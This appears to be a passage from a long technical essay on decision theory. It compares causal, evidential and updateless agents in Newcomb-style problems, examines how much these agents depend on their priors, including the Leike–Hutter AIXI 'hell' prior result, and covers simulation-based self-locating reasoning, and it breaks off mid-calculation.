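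Suppose the agent follows whichever prior it is given. In the anti-Newcomb game, it plans to two-box in a Newcomb's problem it is certain it will never face. If it did face one, it would receive the other prior and one-box. A predictor who takes this into account won't pay the $1,000, so the agent can't count on winning both games by changing its prior between them. An agent with one policy for both games needs a prior that gives weight to both, so the best policy again depends on whether the anti-Newcomb game is more than 999 times as common as Newcomb's problem.

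### Why a CDT agent takes both boxes

An agent that compares policies and is certain it is in Newcomb's problem takes one box. A CDT agent that is equally certain takes both boxes, so the delta function over games can't be the reason the CDT agent takes both.

This is because the two agents hold different things fixed. Sjölander's causal model of Newcomb's problem has arrows from the agent's decision theory to its act and to the prediction. There is no arrow from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes first. Changing only the act therefore leaves the prediction as it was, while changing the decision theory may also change the prediction.

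Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should promote to maximize people's average earnings. Suppose each person follows either CDT and takes both boxes, or EDT and takes one. CDT followers earn more on average only if switching people from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by less than $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about followers of either theory, the switch raises that probability by 98 percentage points.

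If the predictor uses only traits such as age, sex and education, which a person's decision theory doesn't affect, the switch doesn't change the prediction. Everyone then does best to take both boxes, however accurate the predictor has been. So even an agent that chooses a policy by asking what that policy would cause has to know how the predictor works before it can conclude that one-boxing is better.

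### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs to compare decision theories. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A mechanised graph gives every variable a second node, for the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind an agent's decision is its decision rule, which amounts to its policy when it has only one decision to make. In Newcomb's problem, two chains lead from the rule to the payoff:

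- decision rule → act → payoff
- decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → payoff

A CDT agent imagines intervening on its act. This cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the imagined change has no bearing on the prediction, and the agent considers only the act's own effects. An EDT agent treats its act as evidence about its rule, so it reasons from the act back to the rule and then down the second chain to the contents of the box. An agent that intervenes on the rule changes what happens along both chains.

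MacDermott and colleagues then classify theories by whether the agent is "updateful" or "updateless" and by the kind of "if" it uses. An updateful agent chooses an act and conditions on what it has observed, while an updateless agent chooses a decision rule and doesn't condition. The "if" may be evidential, causal or functional. A functional "if" treats the output of the agent's algorithm as affecting every copy of the algorithm and every accurate prediction of its output.

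The table below groups the evidential and functional kinds as non-causal. It shows what each agent chooses in Newcomb's problem, in a version where both boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million, and in the token game against an exact copy.

| | Causal "if" | Non-causal "if" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an act after updating | CDT: two boxes; two boxes if transparent; keeps its token | EDT: one box; two boxes if transparent; gives its token |
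| Choose a policy before updating | Updateless CDT: one box; one box if transparent; keeps its token | UDT: one box; one box if transparent; gives its token |

Dai meant UDT to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues prefer to read it as functional, partly because it seems to differ from updateless EDT on problems like the smoking lesion. UDT belongs in the right-hand column on either reading.

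In the ordinary version, a CDT agent takes both boxes because it uses a causal "if" and applies it to a single act. It would take one box if it used a different "if" or chose a policy instead of an act. In the token game, choosing a policy isn't enough. An agent and its copy have the same rule because they come from the same source code, and neither one's rule causes the other's. An updateless CDT agent therefore holds the copy's rule fixed and keeps its token.

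The right-hand column is not always better. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a trading program that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the program perfectly, may send it a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. The message explains all this.

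An EDT program that gets the message pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, while a CDT program refuses because paying can't prevent one. The EDT program loses $100.2 million on average and the CDT program loses $0.6 million, although both act after updating.

### Two transparent boxes

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem can show what updating does, unlike the ordinary version, in which the agent observes nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box. In the transparent version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million there. The agent then looks and sees the million.

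Once it has conditioned on this, a CDT agent compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,001,000 for both, and takes both. An EDT agent does the same. In the ordinary version it took one box because doing so was evidence that the $1,000,000 was there, but now it can see the contents, so its choice provides no further evidence about them. Neal reports that supporters of both theories widely consider it rational to take both boxes here.

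With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the four possible policies have these average payoffs:

| If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

CDT and EDT agents both follow the third policy, so 99 times in 100 they find the second box empty and leave with $1,000. An EDT agent's loss comes from updating alone, since the same agent takes one box when it can't see inside. After it updates, its posterior over the contents is a delta function with all its weight on "full", and this reverses its choice. A CDT agent would have taken both boxes even without updating.

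Either agent would gladly have committed itself in advance to taking one box if it saw the million. MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent can get the same result without a chance to commit, by acting as it would have committed itself to act. To do this, they say, the agent has to choose its decision rule instead of its act and stop conditioning on what it observes.

If the agent chooses a rule but still conditions on seeing the million, a rule of taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and a rule of taking one is worth $1,000,000, so it takes both. If it stops conditioning but still uses a causal "if" to choose an act, its credence that the second box is full doesn't change with its act, so taking both is again worth $1,000 more. If it makes both changes, it compares the four policies in the table and picks the first. It then uses what it sees only to determine which part of the policy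 to carry out.

MacDermott and colleagues add that, for an agent that conditions on its observations, it is hard to construct a reasonable problem where choosing a rule differs from choosing an act. But the ordinary Newcomb's problem seems to be such a problem. The agent has no relevant observation to condition on, and on their own graph a causal agent takes both boxes if it chooses an act but only one box if it chooses a rule. The second change is needed only when the agent has observed something that depends on the prediction.

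In some versions of the transparent game, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will take one box or two. An agent that takes both boxes when it sees the million, and one box when it doesn't, would make any such forecast wrong. Neal points out that an agent with the opposite policy would make any forecast right. MacDermott and colleagues avoid both problems by having the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing the million, which every policy in the table specifies.

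An agent can also infer what is in a closed box. Neal discusses a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which a game show contestant faces a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and the predictor asked only whether she was one. Her classmates scoff at anyone who takes one box. She can work out that people like her nearly always take both, that the predictor knows this, and that the closed box is therefore empty. She would learn almost nothing more about the box from her own choice, so an EDT agent in her position would take both.

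## Whether acting on the posterior avoids the choice of a prior

In the 2014 exchange, dankane's defence of CDT came down to four claims:

1. A CDT agent's act depends only on its posterior.
2. The agent can therefore ignore every possibility that its evidence has ruled out.
3. Nobody can work out in practice what a prior over all possible worlds implies.
4. So a CDT agent escapes a difficulty that a UDT agent has to face.

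Claim 1 follows from the definition of CDT and also holds for EDT. Claims 2 and 3 are largely right, but claim 4 doesn't follow from them, because evidence removes only part of the prior from the agent's calculation and the agent still needs a source for the rest.

### What the agent can ignore

Suppose two CDT agents expect to face either Newcomb's problem or the anti-Newcomb game, but disagree about which is more likely. Both then find themselves in front of the two boxes.

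| | Newcomb's problem, box full | Newcomb's problem, box empty | Anti-Newcomb game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's prior | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The other agent's prior | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Posterior of both agents | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Before they saw the boxes, one agent thought the anti-Newcomb game 1.5 times as likely as Newcomb's problem, and the other thought it 24 times as likely. That disagreement no longer affects what they do. This is the advantage dankane had in mind, and it is real. But the 0.75 comes from the three-to-one ratio of "full" to "empty", which was already in both agents' priors.

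"Ruled out" also has to mean a probability of exactly zero, and most evidence doesn't lower a probability that far. A doctor may be 99.9% sure that a patient isn't allergic to a drug, but if the reaction would be ten thousand times as bad as the illness, the remaining 0.1% chance means the doctor shouldn't prescribe it. Whether that chance is 0.1% or 0.001% depends partly on how common the doctor thought the allergy was before seeing the evidence.

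### Priors that nobody can compute

The Kolmogorov prior, which dankane called impossible to work with, goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. A hypothesis whose shortest program is n bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe the obstacles to using the mixture. A program can list all the hypotheses, but some of them stop making predictions partway through a sequence. No algorithm can filter those out, so the mixture has to include them too. A program can compute lower bounds that converge to the probability the mixture gives a sequence, but it can't tell how far each bound is from that probability.

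The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) maintains that the prior is not arbitrary, because it is motivated from first principles. That motivation is a reason to favour short programs, but it doesn't determine which language to use when measuring their length.

So dankane was right about the Kolmogorov prior, but conditioning on evidence doesn't make it any easier to use. To forecast the next observation, an agent takes the prior probability of everything it has seen together with that observation, and divides it by the prior probability of everything it has seen so far. It can approximate both probabilities only from below, so its estimate of the ratio may be too high or too low, and a CDT agent that really used this prior would not know its own posterior.

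One could reply that nobody makes decisions this way. A sensible agent considers a few hypotheses and looks for evidence about them, such as the predictor's track record. This helps dankane's case somewhat, because an agent can learn a good deal from a track record about how often the opaque box is full, but nobody has a comparable record of how often people offer the anti-Newcomb game. A CDT agent may therefore need only the parts of the prior that are easier to judge.

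### How the posterior inherits the prior

Bayes' rule shows most clearly what the agent still needs when we write it in terms of odds. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E,

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Updating on the evidence multiplies the prior odds by this ratio.

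For example, suppose the predictor fills the opaque box for a player who then leaves without choosing. A CDT agent may buy the box unopened for $500,000. If its credence that the box is full is c, its expected gain from buying is c × $1,000,000 − $500,000, so it should buy only if c exceeds one half. Before deciding, the agent can weigh the box on a scale that is right 80% of the time, whether the box is full or empty. Suppose the scale indicates that the box is full. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

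| Prior credence that the box is full | Posterior odds, full to empty | Posterior credence | Average gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | $300,000 |
| 0.1 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 | −$192,000 |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −$500,000 |

All three agents follow CDT and have the same evidence, but only the one that started at 0.5 buys the box. If a second, independent weighing gives the same result, the agent that started at 0.1 reaches odds of 16 to 9, or a credence of 0.64, and buys too. The agent that started at zero will refuse however often it weighs the box.

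This dependence is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever c is. The agent needs a value for c when neither act is better in every case.

An agent that acts on its posterior still commits itself to a prior, because the formula also works backwards. If it has a credence of 0.8 after one weighing and accepts that the scale is right 80% of the time, it has committed itself to even odds before the weighing. This is true even if the agent skips the prior and asks itself how confident it is now, as a defender of dankane might suggest. People often do this, and it may be the more reliable method.

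Coherence also doesn't determine which of its judgements the agent should trust. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, imagines someone who thinks that all 32 possible results of five coin tosses are equally likely, and also thinks that four or five heads are more likely than heads on both of the first two tosses. These judgements conflict, because the first implies that the probabilities of those events are 6/32 and 8/32. The person has to revise something, but the theory doesn't determine what. An agent that directly reports its posterior faces the same problem if that posterior conflicts with its other beliefs.

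### When evidence overwhelms the prior

The best support for dankane comes from theorems about what happens to posteriors as evidence accumulates. Stewart and Nielsen explain in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* that Bayesians have long used these theorems to answer the complaint that priors are subjective. If people with different priors end up with nearly the same posterior, the choice of prior matters less.

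Savage proves a simple version, in which a person has a finite list of hypotheses and makes a long series of observations. Each hypothesis gives fixed probabilities for the result of an observation, and the observations are independent given the hypothesis. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by a likelihood ratio, so the logarithms of these ratios add up. When one hypothesis is true, the average logarithm in its favour is positive, unless its rival gives the same probabilities. By the law of large numbers, the odds in favour of the true hypothesis then almost certainly grow without limit.

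With the scale, each correct reading multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 4, and each wrong one divides them by 4. Ten weighings of a full box will typically give eight correct readings and two wrong ones, which together multiply the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096. The agent that started at 0.1 now has odds of about 455 to 1 that the box is full. A bad prior only delays these agents, and even one that started at a million to one against would typically reach even odds after about 17 weighings.

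*An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* (2012) states that Savage's investigators come to agree under two conditions. They must already agree on which hypotheses have probability zero and on how likely each observation is under each hypothesis.

Without the second kind of agreement, shared evidence can increase disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart give an example in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* with a fair coin and an unrelated proposition G. One agent has a credence of 0.1 in G and the other 0.9. Both have a credence of 0.5 that either the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. After they see the coin land heads, the first agent's credence in that statement falls to 0.1 and the second's rises to 0.9, though neither has made a mistake.

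In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general theorem, which doesn't require the observations to be independent. Suppose two agents assign probabilities to events in the same infinite sequence of observations, and the first gives probability zero to every event that the second does. Then the first agent must give probability 1 to their forecasts of the entire future converging as they observe the same data. Here, the distance between their forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same future event. If each agent gives probability zero to every event that the other does, both must give probability 1 to this convergence.

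QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two agents who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At first, one gives heads a probability of 0.11 and the other 0.89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. The distance between their forecasts of the whole future falls more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23. This distance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so reaching 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

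The theorem doesn't strictly cover this simulation, because both agents spread their credence over a continuous range of biases and so give probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.65. QuantEcon uses a different theorem to explain why they still converge.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition about zero probabilities is essentially necessary. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require it, and that when there are enough possibilities, every agent has to give some of them probability zero. Under their weaker condition, an agent is guaranteed to be certain only that the two will either reach consensus or end up polarised.

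The theorem also describes what an agent expects, not what will happen. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on its Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs. Savage concedes that evidence makes people's opinions similar but not identical. For any fixed plan of observations, however extensive, there are typically pairs of opinions that nobody can expect it to bring close together, even though neither opinion is extreme in any precise sense.

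Similar opinions are often good enough for making decisions. An agent with a credence of 0.51 buys the box for $500,000 and one with a credence of 0.49 doesn't, but each thinks the other's choice costs only $10,000 on average.

None of this helps a UDT agent with the probabilities that a CDT agent can ignore. Consider two UDT agents in counterfactual mugging, where paying is the better policy if the rewarding side of the coin has a prior probability above 1/101. One agent gives that side a probability of 1/2 and the other gives it 1/200. After the coin lands on the losing side, the first pays and the second refuses, and seeing the result doesn't reduce their disagreement. Two CDT agents with these priors would both refuse.

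A UDT agent can still learn from earlier tosses, because it can choose a policy of acting differently after different records of those tosses. If both agents had seen the same coin tossed a thousand times before the game, and neither had started out certain of its bias, they would probably make the same choice. But the result of the toss used in the game can't change the weights they give to its two sides.

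### Priors that experience never corrects

The convergence theorems assume that the same evidence arrives whatever the agent does. But an agent's acts partly determine what it sees, so a bad prior can lead it to avoid the evidence that would correct that prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI starts with a version of the Kolmogorov prior over environments, updates on everything it observes, and chooses acts to maximise its expected future reward. This is what dankane recommends, with the prior dankane had in mind. The environments in this theory respond only to AIXI's acts, not to its policy, so the proof doesn't depend on a predictor.

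Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of its expected rewards. The construction begins with any policy a program can carry out, however poor, and a small number ε.

- Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves just as AIXI's ordinary prior would predict, as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever departs from it, every later reward is 0. They call this outcome hell.
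- They build a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2.

As long as the agent follows the policy, both parts of the new prior assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. This makes the likelihood ratio in the odds formula 1 at every step, so the odds of hell stay at 1 to ε.

Suppose ε is 0.01. The agent is then about 99% sure that any departure from the policy leads to hell, so it values departing at no more than 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. If it expects 0.3 from following the policy, it keeps following it and never tries a different act, even one that would in fact bring a reward of 1 at every step. It departs only if the reward it expects from the policy falls to around ε.

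This prior gives positive weight to every environment in the theory, including those where departing would bring more reward, so it is not a delta function. The agent also learns. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth. But AIXI never gets evidence about the acts it avoids.

In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. When AIXI repeatedly chooses between slot machines, it can get stuck on any machine that pays something. The proof applies to Bayesian agents generally, with some exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward isn't deterred by the threat of hell. An agent that looks far enough ahead also learns to act well in a class of environments where it can always return to the states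 it has left.

Passive prediction is much less sensitive to the prior than acting is. Leike and Hutter relate the harmful prior to a change of programming language. With ε at 0.01, a program for the ordinary language needs at most seven extra bits to run in the harmful one. A difference like this raises the limit on a purely predictive agent's total errors by a fixed amount, but it can lead an agent that acts to follow a terrible policy instead of a good one.

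Even for prediction, the reassurance is limited, because *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) observes that the error bounds for any particular sequence are finite but can be arbitrarily large. The paper partly answers which languages are natural by giving a condition that any suitable class of languages would have to meet.

Later work has accepted the result and looked for remedies. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the threat of hell as its example of a prior that keeps AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and suggests making the agent explore more. One way to do this is Thompson sampling, in which the agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true.

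Leike and Hutter describe an agent that explores enough to do well in the long run whatever the programming language, but it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It also doesn't always take the action that is best according to its posterior.

*From AGI to ASI* defends AIXI on the ground that no other agent earns a higher average reward, weighted by the universal prior. But AIXI with the harmful prior is also optimal under its own prior, even though it can score close to the minimum under another universal prior.

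Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that an agent can update perfectly, act on its posterior and still never recover from a harmful prior. Nobody would choose the harmful prior on purpose, Leike and Hutter themselves call it unnatural, and the theorem doesn't establish that ordinary priors behave this badly.

### A prior about the predictor

Even in Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts on its posterior may need a prior to choose between one box and two. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) analyses a version in which the predictor uses its data to estimate the probability that the player will take one box, then fills the opaque box with that probability. If the estimate is 60%, the box has a 60% chance of being full.

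The player isn't sure what she will do, and gives one-boxing a probability p. She believes that the predictor shares her prior and has all of her data and perhaps more. Its estimate may therefore be higher or lower than p, but on average she expects it to equal p. Write σ² for the variance she expects, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and p. Hoang derives the probability that the box is full, given each choice:

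- If she takes one box: p + σ²/p
- If she takes both: p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference is σ² / (p(1 − p)). With $1,000,000 in the opaque box and $1,000 in the other, one-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing when this difference is 0.001 or more.

Suppose two players each give one-boxing a probability of 0.5. One thinks the predictor's extra data will move its estimate to either 40% or 60%. Then σ² is 0.01 and the difference is 0.04, which adds $40,000 to what she expects from the opaque box if she one-boxes, so she gives up the $1,000. The other thinks the data will move the estimate only to 49% or 51%. The difference is then 0.0004, which is worth $400, so she takes both boxes. Both players know which game they are in and disagree only about how much the predictor knows.

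A player who thinks the predictor has no more data than she does expects no variance and takes both boxes. If she thinks it is almost certain to know her choice, the difference approaches 1 and she takes only one box. If she doubts that it shares her prior, she also needs a prior over the priors it might have. Hoang conjectures, but does not prove, that one-boxing would still be the better choice if the predictor were sufficiently well informed and the player gave some probability to its actual prior.

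In these calculations, Hoang conditions on the player's choice, as EDT does, and explicitly sets aside the causal method of imagining an intervention. A CDT agent would take both boxes whatever it thought of the predictor's data. But Hoang's players act on their posteriors just as a CDT agent does, and they still need a prior about the predictor. So a CDT agent can do without that prior in Newcomb's problem because it evaluates its options causally, not because it acts on its posterior.

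### The weights that drop out

A hypothesis that the evidence excludes adds nothing to P(E) in Bayes' rule, because it gives the evidence a probability of zero. A CDT agent therefore needs to know how its prior divides credence among the hypotheses that are still possible, but not how much it gave to the others. A UDT agent needs the same information when the payoff in each situation depends only on what the agent does there. When an act also affects the payoff in a situation that the evidence has excluded, the UDT agent needs the prior weight of that situation too.

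| Decision | What a CDT agent needs from its prior | What a UDT agent needs from its prior |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy the absent player's box for $500,000 | The odds that the box is full | The same odds |
| One box or two, when the anti-Newcomb game was also possible | Nothing | The odds between the two games |
| Whether to pay in counterfactual mugging | Nothing | The odds between the two sides of the coin |

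To buy the box sensibly, a CDT agent has to decide how likely the box was to be full before anyone weighed it, even though it never has to decide how common the anti-Newcomb game is.

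## Causal agents that may be inside the prediction

The calculations so far assume that an agent in front of the two boxes knows it is the real player. But the predictor might work by running a detailed simulation of the player and watching what the simulation chooses. The simulation would see the same boxes and have the same thoughts, so an agent couldn't tell whether it was the real player or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

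In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this argument to defend one-boxing without supposing that a choice can affect the past. He returned to it in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he wrote that a player who is "actually" the simulation can affect the prediction "in an ordinary, causal way".

A CDT agent can put this uncertainty straight into its calculation. Let s be its credence that it is the simulation, and suppose that in either case it wants the real player to end up with as much money as possible. If it is the real player, one-boxing loses $1,000 compared with two-boxing. If it is the simulation, one-boxing gains the real player $1,000,000. On average, one-boxing is ahead by

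s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000 = $1,001,000 × s − $1,000.

At s = 1/2, the expected advantage of one-boxing is $499,500. Neal gives the same figure, as do Cooper and colleagues. One-boxing is better whenever s is above 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. The usual argument for two-boxing is that it pays $1,000 more whatever the box contains, but here that is true only if the agent is the real player.

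Neal points out that $499,500 is half of $999,000, the difference between what one-boxers and two-boxers earn when the predictor is almost perfect. The player and the simulation each count only the effect of their own choice, so their two gains add up to the full $999,000.

### Halfing and thirding

A credence of one half is natural if the predictor always runs exactly one simulation. Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is only 75% accurate. A policy of one-boxing then averages $750,000, and a policy of two-boxing averages $251,000. The predictor can reach this accuracy by tossing a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability one half. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box.

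An agent that knows all this faces the boxes once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. In it, a woman wakes once after heads and twice after tails, with no memory of any earlier awakening, and has to say how likely heads is. Halfers answer 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once either way and so has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, because only a third of the awakenings in a long series of trials would follow heads. Both divide their credence in tails equally between the two awakenings, so the agent's credence that it is the simulation is 1/4 if it reasons as a halfer and 1/3 if it reasons as a thirder.

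Both probabilities are far above 1/1001, so the agent one-boxes either way. But if the transparent box holds $400,000 instead of $1,000, thirders and halfers choose differently. One-boxing is still the better policy, averaging $750,000 against $650,000 for two-boxing. A thirder calculates that one-boxing is ahead by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $67,000, and takes one box. A halfer calculates 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000, or −$50,000, and takes both.

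Thirding suits CDT because a CDT agent counts the effect of only one choice at a time. If it will make the same choice twice after tails, the extra weight on tails makes up for the choice it leaves out. An EDT agent already counts both choices, because it treats each as evidence about the other, so thirding makes it double-count them. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), choosing Left pays 5 after heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each of the two awakenings after tails. Before the toss, the expected payoff is 2.5 for Left and 2 for Right. An EDT thirder compares 1/3 × 5 with 2/3 × 4 and chooses Right, while a CDT thirder compares 1/3 × 5 with 2/3 × 2 and chooses Left.

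EDT does better with a form of halfing. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), this combination permits exactly the same policies as CDT with thirding in games where the player never faces the same situation twice.

### The absentminded driver

Economists studied agents who can't tell which of their own choices they are making, and did so well before anyone applied the idea to predictors. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who gets home, which is worth 4, by taking the second exit from a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. His best plan is to turn off with probability 1/3 at each exit he reaches,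 which is worth 4/3 on average.

A driver with this plan always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three. Thirding therefore gives him a credence of 0.6 that he is at the first and 0.4 that he is at the second. A CDT driver asks what he should do now, assuming that he follows the plan at the other intersection:

- Exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- Drive on: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

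The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. But if he asks which exit probability would be best at both intersections from now on, the same beliefs lead him to raise it to 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that a driver has different things to consider when planning and when acting, and that there is no inconsistency.

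A policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere else can't do better by choosing differently here. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan in a problem like the driver's is always ratifiable for a CDT agent with thirding beliefs. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, whom Cooper and colleagues cite, showed that a CDT agent with thirding beliefs could follow any policy that UDT selects if the agent has no memory of earlier observations.

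### Predictors that are not exact copies

In those results, everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask what happens when a predictor or a twin is only partly like the agent. They divide the world into states, and in each state a "dependant" acts. The dependant may be the agent, the predictor or another person. Each dependant has a dependence function, which determines its policy from the agent's policy but doesn't specify how the dependence comes about. If the agent one-boxes with probability x, a perfect predictor fills the box with probability x, and the 75% accurate predictor fills it with probability 0.25 + 0.5x.

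They then ask whether any beliefs about which dependant the agent is would make the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable under CDT. The answer depends on the shape of the dependence function.

| Dependence function | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients | The dependant behaves exactly as if it simulated the agent a fixed number of times. With thirding over the simulations, every optimal policy is ratifiable. |
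| Differentiable (it has a slope everywhere) | Suitable beliefs exist for each policy the agent might expect to follow, and every optimal policy is ratifiable. |
| Continuous (it has no jumps) | A series of simulation models approximates the dependant ever more closely, and some ratifiable policies in these models approach the optimal ones. |
| Discontinuous | In some problems the optimal policy is not ratifiable under any reasonable beliefs. |

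One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora has taken a drug that stops her from forming memories, and she decides on two separate awakenings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability x, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability 1/6 + 2x² − (4/3)x³.

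This seemingly arbitrary formula is what one would get if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each awakening, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation. The optimal policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, is ratifiable given these beliefs.

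In a second version, Theodora's probability of cooperating involves a square root, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues handle such cases with "generalised generalised thirding", which weights each dependant according to how strongly its policy responds to a small change in the agent's. With the weights they choose, Dorothea has a credence of 1/6 that she is herself and 5/6 that she is Theodora, and CDT then permits the optimal policy of always cooperating.

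### Ratifiable policies that do badly

None of these theorems guarantees that a CDT agent will follow the optimal policy. With these beliefs, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise its ex ante value. A policy can meet that condition and still be much worse than a distant alternative. In the first version of the twins' problem, three policies are ratifiable:

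| Dorothea cooperates | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| About 88% of the time | 2.19 |
| Never | 2.08 |
| About 36% of the time | 1.68 |

The last of these is the worst policy available to her.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. When the predictor runs a single simulation, one-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, because its $499,500 advantage doesn't depend on what the agent expects itself to do. Neal analyses a predictor who runs three simulations and follows the majority. The best policy is then to one-box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns an average of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always one-boxing. This policy earns more because the agent occasionally picks up the extra $1,000, while two of the three simulations very rarely two-box together.

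This policy is ratifiable, but so is always two-boxing. An agent that expects its other instances to two-box can't change the majority by itself. If it is a simulation, its choice makes no difference, and if it is the real player, two-boxing gains it $1,000. All the instances therefore two-box, and the player leaves with $1,000. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) states that every game with imperfect recall has at least one policy that satisfies CDT in this sense. Which policy the agent settles on can depend on what it expected itself to do at the start.

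In some problems the optimal policy isn't ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues imagine an agent with a bottle of wine. Drinking it is worth 1 if it is safe and −100 if it is poisoned, and leaving it is worth 0. A predictor poisoned the wine the day before if there was any chance that the agent would drink it. The optimal policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy is sure that the wine is safe, so it gains 1 by drinking if it is the real agent. If it is the predictor's model, its choice doesn't matter, because it expects the real agent to leave the wine alone. It will therefore drink if it has any credence in being the real agent. This happens under every theory of self-locating belief that gives some credence to being an exact copy of the agent that might exist, and none to situations that can't arise.

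The theorems also require the agent and its simulations to randomise independently. Suppose a box costs $1, and the predictor puts $3 in whichever of two boxes the simulation doesn't take. An agent that picks a box at random, independently of its simulation, makes 50 cents on average. If the agent and simulation always make the same random choice, the agent always picks the empty box, so the best policy is to take neither. Cooper and colleagues show that a CDT agent can't ratify this policy. If it expects to take neither box, it thinks the predictor has placed the $3 at random, so it expects to gain 50 cents by buying a box.

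### The two games from 2014

This method also applies to Newcomb's problem and the anti-Newcomb game taken together, though the calculation below is not in any of these papers. As before, p and q are the prior probabilities of meeting the two games. Suppose the host of the anti-Newcomb game decides whether to pay the $1,000 by simulating the agent in front of Newcomb's boxes. An agent that sees the boxes may then be in any of three positions.

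| Position | Thirding weight | Effect of one-boxing instead of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Real player in Newcomb's problem | p | −$1,000 |
| Simulation run by Newcomb's predictor | p | +$1,000,000 |
| Simulation run by the anti-Newcomb host | q | −$1,000 |

To turn the weights into credences, the agent divides each one by 2p + q, which doesn't affect which act comes out ahead. It one-boxes when

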